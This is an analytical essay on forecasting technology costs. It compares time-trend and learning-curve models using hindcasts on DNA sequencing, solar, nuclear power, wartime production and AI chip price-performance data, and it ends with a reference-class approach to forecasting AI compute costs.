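In the newest study in this line, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, published on 26 November, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) regard the choice between the two models as an open question. They collected solar and wind costs for dozens of countries, fitted a model to five-year periods of data, and tested it on the years that followed. The test covered only how far each country's installation and other non-equipment costs differed from the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.78 for solar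 and 0.63 for wind. They did not test the worldwide forecasts again, because the two records would be too short to prove anything.

### Whether production causes the fall

Hindcasts measure accuracy, but a model can forecast accurately while being wrong about causes. This is harmless while conditions stay the same, but it matters when somebody deliberately changes the rate of production, for example by subsidising solar panels or ordering far more chips than usual, and wants to know how this will affect cost.

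The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 how a learning curve can appear where no learning has taken place. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, write his model as two equations. In the first, log cost falls each year by *a*, which is unrelated to production, plus *b* times the growth in cumulative production. In the second, demand grows each year by *d* plus *ε* times the fall in log cost, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

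If production grows exponentially, output and cumulative production grow at the same rate, and the two equations have a simple solution. A forecaster who plots cost against cumulative production will then estimate a learning exponent of:

−(*a* + *bd*) / (*aε* + *d*)

The true effect of production is −*b*, and the estimate equals it only if *a* is zero. Suppose production has no effect, so *b* is 0. Let log cost fall by 0.10 a year for reasons unrelated to production, let demand grow by 0.10 a year on its own, and let *ε* be 1. Production then grows by 0.20 a year, because cheaper goods attract extra buyers. The estimated exponent is −0.10/0.20, or −0.5, which looks like a learning rate of 29%. If a government doubled cumulative production in the hope of a 29% saving, the extra production would not lower costs.

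DNA sequencing after 2007 resembles this example, because cheaper sequencing seems to have caused much of the growth in output. Adding a time trend to the learning curve rarely solves the problem, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that it is almost indistinguishable from a time trend, and the estimates become very unstable when both are in the equation.

Other evidence counts against a pure learning curve. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies can improve considerably before commercial production begins. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and others of fields in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

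The best evidence on causation comes from American factories in the Second World War, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer treated as a natural experiment. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, so low prices were not the main reason orders grew. Price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three used by March 1942, which were led by speed of delivery. Production also rose, levelled off and then fell within a few years, rather than growing steadily over time.

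Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why that helps. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 vehicles a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle kept falling after the peak. Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, labour per vehicle follows a nearly straight line.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data. The first has monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, or for particular factories making them. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third has monthly indices of contract prices for ten categories of purchase. The three researchers jointly estimated the effects of cumulative production and time, and each accounted for about half of the fall in cost.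 They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2022.

The result has several weak points. The average hides large differences between products, some of which barely responded to production. The longest and most detailed records cover labour hours, which a factory can reduce by buying more machines. When Thompson reanalysed the Liberty cargo ships with better data on machinery, most of the apparent learning turned out to come from extra capital. In Mishina's study of the factory that made the B-17 bomber, productivity stopped rising when production slowed, which is not what a cumulative effect would produce. Contracts also gave suppliers little reason to cut costs, since the government renegotiated the price afterwards to allow a "fair profit".

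One bias probably runs the other way. The time trend includes anything that made all the factories more productive at once, which during the war would cover skills and methods learned in producing one weapon and then applied to others. The study may therefore understate how much a nationwide production boom lowers costs. Its data also cannot show whether workers learned by doing or companies with large orders spent more on improving the process.

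### When a learning curve does better

A learning curve can beat a time trend only if the growth of cumulative production changes sharply. Nagy and colleagues had no good examples of this among their 62 technologies, which is one reason their two leading models were hard to tell apart.

The table below uses the learning exponent and growth rate for solar modules to show how much such a change could matter. Each cell gives the cost in five years of a module that costs $100 today. The middle column assumes that the wartime result applies to solar, so that half of the usual fall in cost comes from production and half would have happened anyway.

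| Growth of cumulative production | Time trend | Half from production, half from time | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $55 | $64 | $74 |
| Stays the same | $55 | $55 | $55 |
| Doubles | $55 | $40 | $30 |

The two models give the same forecast if growth stays the same, but if growth doubles, the time-trend forecast is nearly twice the learning-curve forecast. The middle column is the more sensible guess when nobody knows how much of the fall in cost was caused by production, though a 50–50 split measured on wartime tanks and bombers is weak evidence about any particular technology today.

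Forecasting the cost in a given year with a learning curve also requires a forecast of production, because the curve gives the cost after the next doubling but not when that doubling will happen. Any error in the production forecast carries over to the cost forecast. In the example above, a forecaster who expected growth to double would use the learning curve to forecast $30. If growth instead fell by half and the learning curve were perfectly accurate, the actual cost would be $74, and the time trend's forecast of $55 would have been closer.

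Forecasting with the learning curve also requires that production causes the fall in cost. If it does not, the time trend is right in every row of the table, and a forecaster who uses the learning curve will get the cost wrong even after correctly predicting a boom in production.

Solar power may soon test the two models against each other. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the costs of solar modules and of the rest of a solar installation have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Extending that trend gives electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. But if solar and wind kept expanding at their recent rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow. Under plausible scenarios for that slowdown, the learning curve gives $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the gap small beside the general uncertainty of a 24-year forecast,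 but it should start to show up in the data once growth slows.

### Trends that broke outside DNA and chips

Nuclear power in the United States is the best-known counterexample to the idea that building more of something makes it cheaper. After the first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, the cost of electricity from new American reactors varied a great deal but generally rose, by a factor of two or three over the period Farmer and Lafond charted. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

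The size of the increase is uncertain. Another 20-year series in Farmer and Lafond's paper has a drift of +0.13, or about 14% a year, which would be a roughly twelvefold rise. Their chart also shows a rise, but the two are hard to reconcile. They also left nuclear power and 12 other technologies out of their hindcast, so their error estimates don't include a technology whose cost rose like this.

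Part of the explanation is that the product changed. Making power stations safer and cleaner costs money, but a kilowatt-hour from a safer reactor counts as the same unit as one from an older design. Coal plants also became more expensive for this reason, after a much longer decline in costs. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building an American coal plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls caused at least part of the rise. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from nearly seventy years of data would have wrongly predicted that costs would keep falling.

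A cost trend can also change because one part of the cost stops falling or never fell. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the cost of installing them and connecting the site has not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single drift fitted to the total cost would miss that the total falls more slowly as turbines become a smaller share of it.

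Solar module prices had fallen for decades, but the decline slowed early in the 2000s, and prices rose temporarily later that decade. Nagy and colleagues attributed the rise to more expensive materials and other causes, and noted that industry experts expected it to pass. The rise was more like the 2026 increase in AI server prices, when memory became more expensive, than like the nuclear case, because solar modules had not become harder to make.

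The experts were right. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, solar electricity is now about ten times cheaper than in 2006, a fall of roughly 11% a year, which is close to the long-run rate. But the data available at the time could not have settled the question on their own. Alberth found that the learning rate in solar prices up to 2003 had already dropped, and he could not tell whether the drop was permanent or temporary.

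The two ways of fitting a trend handle such a pause differently. Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through the whole solar record up to 2009, so their forecast for the next year dropped sharply from the actual price back to the line. A model of yearly changes would have started from the actual price and fallen from there, and the pause would have raised its estimate of volatility. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast has wide error bands because of this volatility. Starting from 2013, they expected prices to keep falling about 10% a year, but gave a 5% chance that a module would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

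## Both models applied to DNA sequencing and AI chips

The yearly cost data for sequencing covers a collapse and a slowdown, and the AI chip data covers three years of quarterly sales. Neither model handles the sequencing data, and fitting the chip data can give almost any learning rate between 1% and 27%, depending on which quarters a forecaster uses. The published drifts and volatilities come first, and the forecasts and fits that follow are original calculations from published figures.

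### Five years ahead from the published estimates

Farmer and Lafond fitted the time-trend model to both sequencing and transistors. For sequencing, they used one NHGRI cost per genome for each year from 2001 to 2013, adjusted for inflation. These 13 costs give 12 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.84 (a fall of 57% a year) and a volatility of 0.83. Their transistor data cover 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 (a fall of 39% a year) and a volatility of 0.24.

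The error formula, *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), gives the variance of the forecast error. For sequencing five years ahead, the term in parentheses is 5 + 25/12, or 7.08, so the variance is 0.83² × 7.08, or 4.88, and the standard deviation is 2.21. Because the error is in log cost, one standard deviation is a factor of e^2.21, or about 9, in dollars. For transistors, the term in parentheses is 5 + 25/37, or 5.68, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57 and a factor of 1.8.

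| | DNA sequencing | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.84 | −0.50 |
| Volatility | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Yearly changes in the record | 12 | 37 |
| Forecast after five years for something that costs $100 today | $1.50 | $8.20 |
| One-standard-deviation error | factor of 9.1 | factor of 1.8 |
| Range | $0.16 to $13.70 | $4.60 to $14.50 |

If the model is right, a five-year sequencing forecast will miss by more than a factor of nine about one time in three. Farmer and Lafond needed a carry-over of 0.63 to match real forecast errors, and including it raises the factors to 18 for sequencing and 2.1 for transistors.

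Most of the volatility in sequencing comes from the year to October 2008, when the cost of a genome in current dollars fell by a factor of 21. That drop accounts for 65% of the squared departures from the average, and without it the volatility falls from 0.83 to 0.47. The model assumes that every year's surprise comes from the same distribution, but sequencing had one very large surprise and eleven much smaller ones. The model's five-year range is therefore too wide unless laboratories change their method, in which case it is too narrow.

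Costs after 2013 can be used to test the published estimates. A genome cost $5,096 in October 2013, so a drift of −0.84 predicts a cost of about $76 five years later. The actual cost in November 2018 was $1,392, about 18 times the prediction, or slightly less after adjusting for inflation. Although the prediction was far too low, the error is only 1.3 standard deviations, well within what the formula allows.

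### Hindcasts from 2007 and 2012

A forecaster in October 2007 did not have those estimates, because the collapse had not happened yet. The hindcasts here use only what was known at the time and fit the drift to the previous five annual changes, as Farmer and Lafond did in their tests. Since the drift depends only on the first and last cost, the method assumes that the next five years will repeat the last five. If the cost fell tenfold over the last five years, the forecast is another tenfold fall.

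The cost of a genome fell from $61.4 million in September 2002 to $7.15 million in October 2007, a factor of 8.6. Assuming the cost would fall by the same factor again gives a forecast of $831,000 for October 2012. The actual cost was $6,618, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 126.

The forecast's range was also misleadingly narrow. The five changes up to 2007 were similar, with a volatility of 0.20, which gives an error factor of 1.9 and a range of $440,000 to $1.57 million. The actual cost was more than seven standard deviations below the forecast. Even with the carry-over and the fat-tailed Student distribution that Farmer and Lafond use for short records, the chance of a fall that steep was about one in 500. That figure is rough because their approximation is weak with only five changes.

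The five years before October 2012 included the whole collapse. The cost fell by a factor of 1,080 over that period, so the method forecasts $6.13 for October 2017. NHGRI has no figure for that month, but the cost was $1,134 in August 2017 and $1,844 in November. The forecast was too low by a factor of 185 to 300.

This second miss was larger than the first but less surprising, because the volatility of the five changes was now 1.06. That gives an error factor of 29 and a range from $0.21 to $178. The actual cost was 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations above the forecast. A forecaster in 2012 who took the range seriously would have known that the trend was a poor guide to future costs, but a range of nearly a thousandfold is too wide to help plan a budget.

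Cruder forecasts made in 2012 would have done better. A forecast of no change, $6,618, would have been too high by a factor of 4 to 6. Extending the average rate since 2001 would have given $85, too low by a factor of 13 to 22. Using the rate from before costs collapsed would have given $770, too low by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.4. But making that last forecast in 2012 would have required believing that five recent years of very rapid progress were a one-off.

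Two starting years could be unrepresentative, so the table below repeats the exercise for every starting year from 2006 to 2015. Costs are for October of each year, except September in 2001 and 2002 and November from 2016 on.

| Forecast made in | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2011 | $1,152,000 | $7,743 | Too high by a factor of 149 |
| 2007 | 2012 | $831,000 | $6,618 | Too high by a factor of 126 |
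| 2008 | 2013 | $2,921 | $5,096 | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| 2009 | 2014 | $267 | $5,731 | Too low by a factor of 21 |
| 2010 | 2015 | $61 | $1,245 | Too low by a factor of 20 |
| 2011 | 2016 | $5.72 | $1,356 | Too low by a factor of 237 |
| 2012 | 2017 | $6.13 | $1,844 | Too low by a factor of 301 |
| 2013 | 2018 | $76 | $1,392 | Too low by a factor of 18 |
| 2014 | 2019 | $467 | $695 | Too low by a factor of 1.5 |
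| 2015 | 2020 | $53 | $512 | Too low by a factor of 10 |

The median error is a factor of about 21. Only the forecasts from 2006 and 2007 were too high, because the collapse was not yet in the data. The other eight were too low, because the collapse stayed in the five-year window long after it had ended and was extrapolated as if it were the normal rate of progress.

The 2008 forecast came close by accident. It was based on four years in which the cost of Sanger sequencing fell slowly and one year in which sequencing costs collapsed. The average rate of decline over those five years happened to resemble the average over the next five, when costs fell steeply for three more years and then very little for two.

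The ten tests are not independent, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and the whole table reflects the collapse after 2007, the slowdown after 2011 and the drop in 2015. Inflation makes little difference, because it affects both the trend and the years the trend is supposed to predict.

The choice of cost measure matters much more. Cost per megabase ignores the higher coverage that parallel machines need. Using it would make the 2007 forecast too high by a factor of 628 and the 2012 forecast too low by a factor of up to about 1,500. These errors are five times those in the table.

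### Why sequencing cannot test a learning curve

Lafond and colleagues lacked production data for sequencing, but these data have since appeared. Wetterstrand and LoTempio list the cumulative output of the NHGRI-funded centres, which grew 1.2-million-fold, from 16,200 megabases in September 2001 to 19.9 billion megabases in May 2022.

According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, NHGRI's staff expected "experience curve effects" to lower sequencing costs once the Human Genome Project had finished, because a second attempt tends to be cheaper than the first. The new series appears at first to support this expectation. Its first and last points give a learning exponent of −0.98 for cost per megabase against cumulative output, meaning that cost fell by an average of 49% with each doubling of output.

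The centres' spending explains that suspiciously neat result. Multiplying each quarter's output by its cost per megabase gives what the centres spent on the sequencing they reported.

| Quarter ending | Output, megabases | Cost per megabase | Output × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 30,364 | $397 | $12.1 million |
| October 2011 | 104.8 million | $0.086 | $9.0 million |
| November 2019 | 1.63 billion | $0.0077 | $12.6 million |

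Between the first and last rows, output grew about 54,000-fold while spending hardly changed. Spending was between $5 million and $16 million in most quarters from 2007 to 2020. The centres had a roughly fixed sum to spend and sequenced as much DNA as it would buy, so output doubled when the cost per megabase halved.

With a fixed budget, the estimated learning exponent is −1 regardless of how much learning occurred. Nordhaus's formula for the estimate is −(*a* + *bd*) / (*aε* + *d*). Under a fixed budget, demand grows only when the cost falls, so *d* = 0, and it grows in proportion, so *ε* = 1. The formula then reduces to −*a*/*a*, and *b*, the true effect of production, drops out. The measured −0.98 is therefore compatible with any amount of learning, from none to strong.

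The learning rate varies widely over shorter periods. It was 40% from 2001 to October 2007, 58% during the collapse to October 2011, 27% from then until April 2015 and 28% from July 2015 to May 2022. If production were the cause, there is no obvious reason why a doubling should have cut costs so much more during the collapse than after it, but a change of method easily explains the difference.

A hindcast shows how a learning curve can appear to succeed on such data. The table uses the cost per megabase because the centres counted their output in megabases. The hindcast fits the learning exponent to the previous five yearly changes, using Lafond and colleagues' method.

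| | From 2007, for October 2012 | From 2012, for November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend | $46 | $0.000014 |
| Learning curve, with the actual future output | $0.99 | $0.0045 |
| Learning curve, with output growing as it had before | $55 | $0.000013 |
| Actual cost | $0.074 | $0.020 |

When given the actual future output, the learning curve's forecasts from 2007 and 2012 are wrong by factors of 14 and 4.5, while the time trend's are wrong by factors of 628 and about 1,500. Studies that compare the two models usually supply actual future output, and such a comparison would strongly favor the learning curve here.

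The learning curve beat the time trend only because it was given the centres' actual future output. Anyone who knew in 2007 that the centres would multiply their cumulative output by 1,400 in five years, on a shrinking budget, could have worked out without any theory of learning that the cost per megabase was about to collapse. A forecaster in 2007 did not know this. Output had been growing by about 60% a year, and extending that growth would have given a learning-curve forecast of $55 per megabase, slightly worse than the time trend's.

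The centres' output is also the wrong measure of experience, because the companies that make the machines and chemicals sell them worldwide, and whatever they learn comes from their total sales. The centres' cumulative output rose by only 3.5% between November 2020 and May 2022, while laboratories elsewhere kept buying machines and sequencing DNA.

A proper test would need data on how much DNA the world sequenced each year, and a period when demand rose or fell for reasons unrelated to cost. The second is harder to find, because demand rises as sequencing gets cheaper. No published series seems to meet both requirements.

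### A learning rate for AI chips

AI chips look like a better subject. Epoch AI publishes a quarterly table of spending and performance per dollar for the main chips, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Multiplying the two for each chip and adding the results gives the compute sold each quarter, which serves as the measure of production.

Unlike the centres' sequencing budgets, buyers' spending on AI chips rose steeply, growing 16-fold over the period. Performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, so the compute sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Most of the growth in production therefore came from buyers wanting more chips rather than from chips getting cheaper, which is the kind of variation needed to test for learning.

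Cumulative sales since January 2023 grew from about 0.13 million H100-equivalents (the computing speed of that many Nvidia H100s) at the end of the first quarter of 2023 to about 22 million at the end of 2025, which is 7.4 doublings. Average performance per dollar rose 2.54-fold over the same period, or 13.5% per doubling. The cost of a unit of speed therefore fell by 12% per doubling, which is the fitted learning rate.

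This figure combines two periods with very different learning rates, before and after the middle of 2024. In the first five quarters after the starting point, cumulative sales doubled 4.6 times and performance per dollar rose by 6%, a learning rate of about 1%. In the next six, sales doubled 2.8 times and performance per dollar rose by 138%, a learning rate of 27%.

Counting earlier chips changes the answer again. Buyers already owned AI chips in January 2023, and a learning curve should include the experience of making them. That stock can reasonably be estimated in two ways. Lafond and colleagues assume that output had always grown at the average rate seen in the data, which implies about 0.33 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and working back from the end of 2025 at that rate gives about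 0.63 million.

| Chips sold before 2023 | Whole period | To mid-2024 | After mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 12% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.33 million H100-equivalents | 15% | 2% | 28% |
| 0.63 million H100-equivalents | 17% | 3% | 29% |

Counting the earlier chips raises the estimated learning rate because it reduces the number of doublings. The 0.63 million earlier chips are few compared with the 22 million sold since, but they are nearly five times the first quarter's sales, and a learning curve gives early doublings the same weight as late ones. A large allowance for earlier production also contributed to an absurdly strong learning effect for US milk.

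Other defensible choices move the result just as far:

- A straight line through all twelve quarters, instead of a comparison of the first and last, gives 13%.
- The method of Lafond and colleagues, applied to quarterly changes, gives 6%. It puts the most weight on quarters with the largest growth in production, which were the early ones, when performance per dollar was flat or falling.
- Starting the comparison one quarter later gives 16%, because average performance per dollar dropped between the first and second quarters of 2023.
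- A forecaster who ran the calculation at the end of 2024 would have got 6%, and one who ran it six months later 11%.

These figures all come from one data set about one product, yet they differ by far more than rounding or small errors in the chip prices could explain. A learning rate is useful for forecasting only if it is stable, and here it depends mainly on how much of the period falls before Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived in volume.

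Cumulative sales rose every quarter, while the switch to Blackwell raised performance per dollar in a single step. The slope of a learning curve fitted to that step depends only on how much performance per dollar and cumulative sales rose during it. Between the last two quarters of 2025, when the step was nearly complete, the learning rate was back to about 6%.

Someone who believes in learning curves could fairly object that experience takes time to reach a product. Nvidia designed Blackwell before most of the H100s had been sold, and the money and know-how from one generation go into the next, so the doublings of 2023 would have produced their gains in 2025. This may well be true, but twelve quarters of data cannot confirm it, because a model with a lag of unknown length can fit almost any record with one step.

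The H100 allows a different check, closer to Wright's original law, which concerned repeated production of the same aircraft. Cumulative sales of H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI combines, doubled about six times over the three years, while their inflation-adjusted price per unit of speed fell by 20%, a learning rate of about 3.5%. The price includes Nvidia's profit, so the cost of making the chip may have fallen further. Still, buyers gained little from repeated production of the same chip compared with what they gained from a new design.

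Hindcasts from the middle of 2024 fail as badly as the sequencing forecasts, allowing for the shorter horizon. If a unit of compute cost $100 then, extending the trend of the previous five quarters gives $93 at the end of 2025, 18 months later. The learning curve gives $96, even with the actual growth in sales. The true cost was $42, less than half of either forecast.

### Three years beyond the chip record

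Uncertainty about the learning rate matters most in forecasts. The table below shows what compute that cost $100 at the end of 2025 would cost at the end of 2028. For the time trend, it uses Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. For the learning curve, it assumes that cumulative sales grow either 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast quarterly additions have grown since 2024, or 1.5-fold a year if the boom fades.

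| Model | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend | $30 | $30 |
| Learning curve, 27% | $29 | $58 |
| Learning curve, 12% | $61 | $80 |
| Learning curve, 1% | $95 | $98 |

If the boom continues, the time trend and the steepest learning curve predict almost the same cost for the end of 2028, so the actual cost may not show which is right. If sales slow, the predictions differ by a factor of two. The 12% learning rate, which comes from the longest stretch of data, gives a cost twice as high as the time trend even in a boom, although both describe the same twelve quarters. Cumulative sales grew more than fivefold a year in that period, partly because the count started from zero in 2023. A learning rate measured during such rapid growth therefore predicts a much slower fall in cost once growth drops to 2.5-fold a year.

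The spending each row requires also limits which rows are plausible. If cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold a year for three years, quarterly sales of compute rise about 16-fold. At a 27% learning rate, buyers would have to spend 4.6 times the $60 billion a quarter they spent at the end of 2025. At 12% they would have to spend 9.5 times as much as in 2025, about $570 billion a quarter, and at 1% almost 15 times as much. Buyers are unlikely to spend that much, so with a low learning rate sales would probably grow more slowly, and the cost of compute would fall even less.

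The usual error formula is not much help here because Farmer and Lafond's correction for an estimated volatility needs more than three changes, and Epoch AI's data contain only two full yearly changes. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

A rough substitute is to borrow the volatility from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology that improves as fast as AI chips typically has a volatility of about 0.32. With a record of two and three-quarter years, the formula gives an error factor of 2.2 for a forecast three years ahead, so the time trend's forecast of $30 becomes a range of $13 to $68. The forecasts from both of the higher learning rates fall inside that range if the boom continues. Until the record includes several more generations of chips, the short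 record will add more error than the choice between the two models. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has started shipping the next generation, Rubin, which will provide the second step.

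## Whether evidence about DNA transfers to computing

The inference from DNA sequencing to computing, which Kurzweil made most openly, has three steps:

1. Many technologies become cheaper exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year.
2. DNA sequencing and AI compute are both technologies of this kind.
3. The record of sequencing is therefore evidence about the future cost of compute.

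The first two statements are broadly true. The strength of the conclusion depends on how similar such technologies are and whether DNA sequencing is representative of them.

### How different exponential technologies are

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) is the widest survey of improvement rates. It sorts 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates each one's yearly improvement from how central its patents are in the patent citation network. The rates ran from 1.9% a year for hair and wrinkle removal devices to 229% for network management software. The average was 19%, and more than 60% of the technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year.

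Semiconductor devices, the largest group, improved by 42.6% a year on this measure. Enzymatic methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules improved most slowly among the 50 largest groups, at 5.6%. Performance doubles in about 20 months at the first rate and about 12 years at the second, so knowing that a technology improves exponentially narrows the forecast very little.

These are estimates, because only 30 technologies had a measured record to calibrate the method. A closely related patent formula was far off for the two that matter here. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the formula's estimate for genome sequencing as 12% improvement a year, compared with a measured 29%, and for electronic computation as 102%, compared with a measured 33%.

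A constant rate is also least reliable over the few years that most forecasts cover. *The real cost of sequencing* follows Kurzweil in describing a long exponential trend as a chain of S-shaped curves, one for each method. Singh and colleagues reply that the S-shapes disappear over the long run. Both can be right, but if a buyer of AI chips plans three years ahead, costs may follow a single S-curve for that whole period.

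### Why sequencing is a biased sample

DNA sequencing became famous because its cost fell unusually fast. Its drift of −0.84 was the largest among the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, well ahead of hard disks at −0.58. The median drift was about −0.07, a fall of 7% a year. Besides sequencing, only four technologies had a drift steeper than −0.12, all of them computer hardware: hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes.

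Even that list makes technology in general look more successful than it is, because Farmer and Lafond chose data sets mainly by availability, and people probably keep better records of technologies that succeed. Robeco cites a still narrower list of technologies as reasons to expect cheaper AI. It includes transistors, solar modules, batteries and DNA sequencing but leaves out nuclear power.

Human Progress' *the fastest learning curve in history* describes a fall in the cost of sequencing a genome from $1 billion to $100 over 20 years, which is 6.5% a month, or 55% a year. In NHGRI's data, the cost falls by an average of 44% a year. The first rate is higher because it compares the approximate cost of the first genome, which included work that nobody had to repeat, with a price that a sequencing company hoped to reach.

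Whether sequencing beats chips at all depends on the years chosen:

| Period for sequencing | Rise in bases per dollar, per year | Chip measure used for comparison | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2004 | 34% | Transistors per processor, 1972 to 2006 | 44% |
| 2001 to 2013 | 132% | Transistors per dollar, 38 years of data | 65% |
| 2015 to 2022 | 15% | GPU speed per dollar, 2006 to 2021 | 33% |

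The rate in the first row comes from Triulzi and Magee, who had only seven data points for sequencing. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the same rate beside 27 others, and sequencing ranks eleventh, behind magnetic storage, LEDs and medical scanners. The rows use different measures for chips, so the gaps between sequencing and chips are approximate. Sequencing improved faster than chips only in the period that includes the collapse in sequencing costs from 2007 to 2011.

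Scientists writing when DNA sequencing costs were falling fastest expected them to fall much further. Physics Today (2010) put the decline at about a factor of ten a year. In 2012, *Sequencing the Connectome*, a proposal to map a brain's wiring by reading DNA barcodes, acknowledged that such progress could not last indefinitely but suggested another hundredfold fall over the next few years. Over more than a decade after that, the cost per megabase fell by a factor of about 15.

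DNA synthesis seldom appears in arguments from biotechnology to computing, though its costs are part of the biotechnology record too. *Comparative analysis of genome code complexity and manufacturability with engineering benchmarks* made the inference in the opposite direction, from computing to DNA, and likened the falling costs of sequencing and synthesis to Moore's law when it considered whether synthetic organisms would be affordable. The comparison fails for column oligos, whose price fell from 10 cents a base in 2006 to 5 cents in 2017. If it had halved every two years, it would have fallen to about 0.2 cents.

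### What a reference class adds

Forecasters can learn more from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one at hand, than from a single case. They find out how the cases in the class ended, then move their own estimate toward the class average and widen their range toward that of the class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces the method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman's standard example is a school curriculum that his team expected to finish within two and a half years but that took eight. After the team made that estimate, a colleague recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven years or more.

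The difficulty is choosing the reference class. According to *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), a class of very similar cases may be too small to be informative, while a large one will include cases that have little to do with the forecast.

Applied to AI chips, the method starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, which is a drift of −0.40 based on less than three years of data. With a volatility of 0.32, taken from other technologies, the drift has a standard error of 0.32/√2.75, or 0.19. If *s* is the spread of drifts within the reference class, the chips' own trend gets a weight of *s*² / (*s*² + 0.19²), and the class average gets the rest. The class average therefore gets more weight when the drifts in the class are more similar. The drifts in the table are Farmer and Lafond's,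 except in the last row, which uses NHGRI's costs since 2015.

| Reference class | Average fall in cost per year | Combined forecast for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 52 improving technologies, without sequencing | 9% | 16% |
| The same 52, plus sequencing | 10% | 20% |
| Four kinds of computer hardware | 38% | 37% |
| The same four, plus sequencing at its 2001 to 2013 rate | 42% | 38% |
| The same four, plus sequencing at its 2015 to 2022 rate | 33% | 33% |

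Basing the forecast on computer hardware instead of all technologies changes it by about 20 percentage points. Adding DNA sequencing data changes it by at most four points, up or down, depending on which years are included.

Computer hardware is a better reference class than all 52 technologies, most of which are chemicals and metals. The calculation also assumes that the drifts follow a bell curve around their average, which is badly wrong for the full set. But Farmer and Lafond published in 2015, so their hardware data cover almost none of the period since wafer prices began to rise sharply, and the 37% rate may be too fast.

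### What drives each cost

DNA sequencing costs are useful for forecasting compute costs only to the extent that the two technologies are similar, and they differ in most of the factors that determine their costs.

| | DNA sequencing | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A human-sized genome, read to a stated coverage | One arithmetic operation, at a precision that varies |
| Change of method | One wholesale replacement, from 2007 | Gradual specialisation of silicon chips |
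| Demand | Grows with patients, samples and research budgets | Spending on AI chips rose 16-fold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Suppliers | Illumina, with serious rivals only recently | Nvidia, plus the chips that large customers design for themselves |
| Limits | A camera must tell neighbouring spots of DNA apart, and people must handle each sample | Transistors leak current, and a number needs at least one bit |
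| Dependence on the other | Sequencers contain chips and need computers | None |

Both units, the sequenced base and the FLOP, have changed somewhat over time. NHGRI required Sanger machines to misread no more than one base in a hundred. The newer machines had no single accepted measure of accuracy, so NHGRI treated the manufacturers' own quality scores as equivalent. The FLOP has changed more, from 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit and 4-bit. For a buyer who cares more about the result than the unit, the price of a genome is more meaningful.

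The two histories differ most in how improvement was organised. The historian David Brock, whom November cites, supports Carlson's point that Moore's law was a plan. Brock credits the US chip industry's trade association with a shared roadmap that turned the law into a "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The real cost of sequencing* describes Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Planned progress, funded by rising investment, may explain why transistor costs were far less volatile than sequencing costs.

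DNA sequencing and AI computing seem most alike in market structure. In each industry, one company has sold most of the machines. Its profit margin could raise prices without explaining a long change in how fast they fall. Demand can also keep growing in both, because every new patient needs sequencing and every use of an AI model needs arithmetic. Carlson's argument that a finished design needs no more DNA applies to synthesis, not sequencing.

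The shared input creates a different problem. As November noted, the comparison partly measures computing against itself. According to a chart caption in the blog post *terrifying beauty of exponential* (2005), the DNA curve tracked computing's to some extent "because it is dependent on it". The dependence is physical in some machines. *DNA storage* lists Ion Torrent's "semiconductor sequencing" among the parallel methods, and Ultima's machine reads DNA on a silicon wafer.

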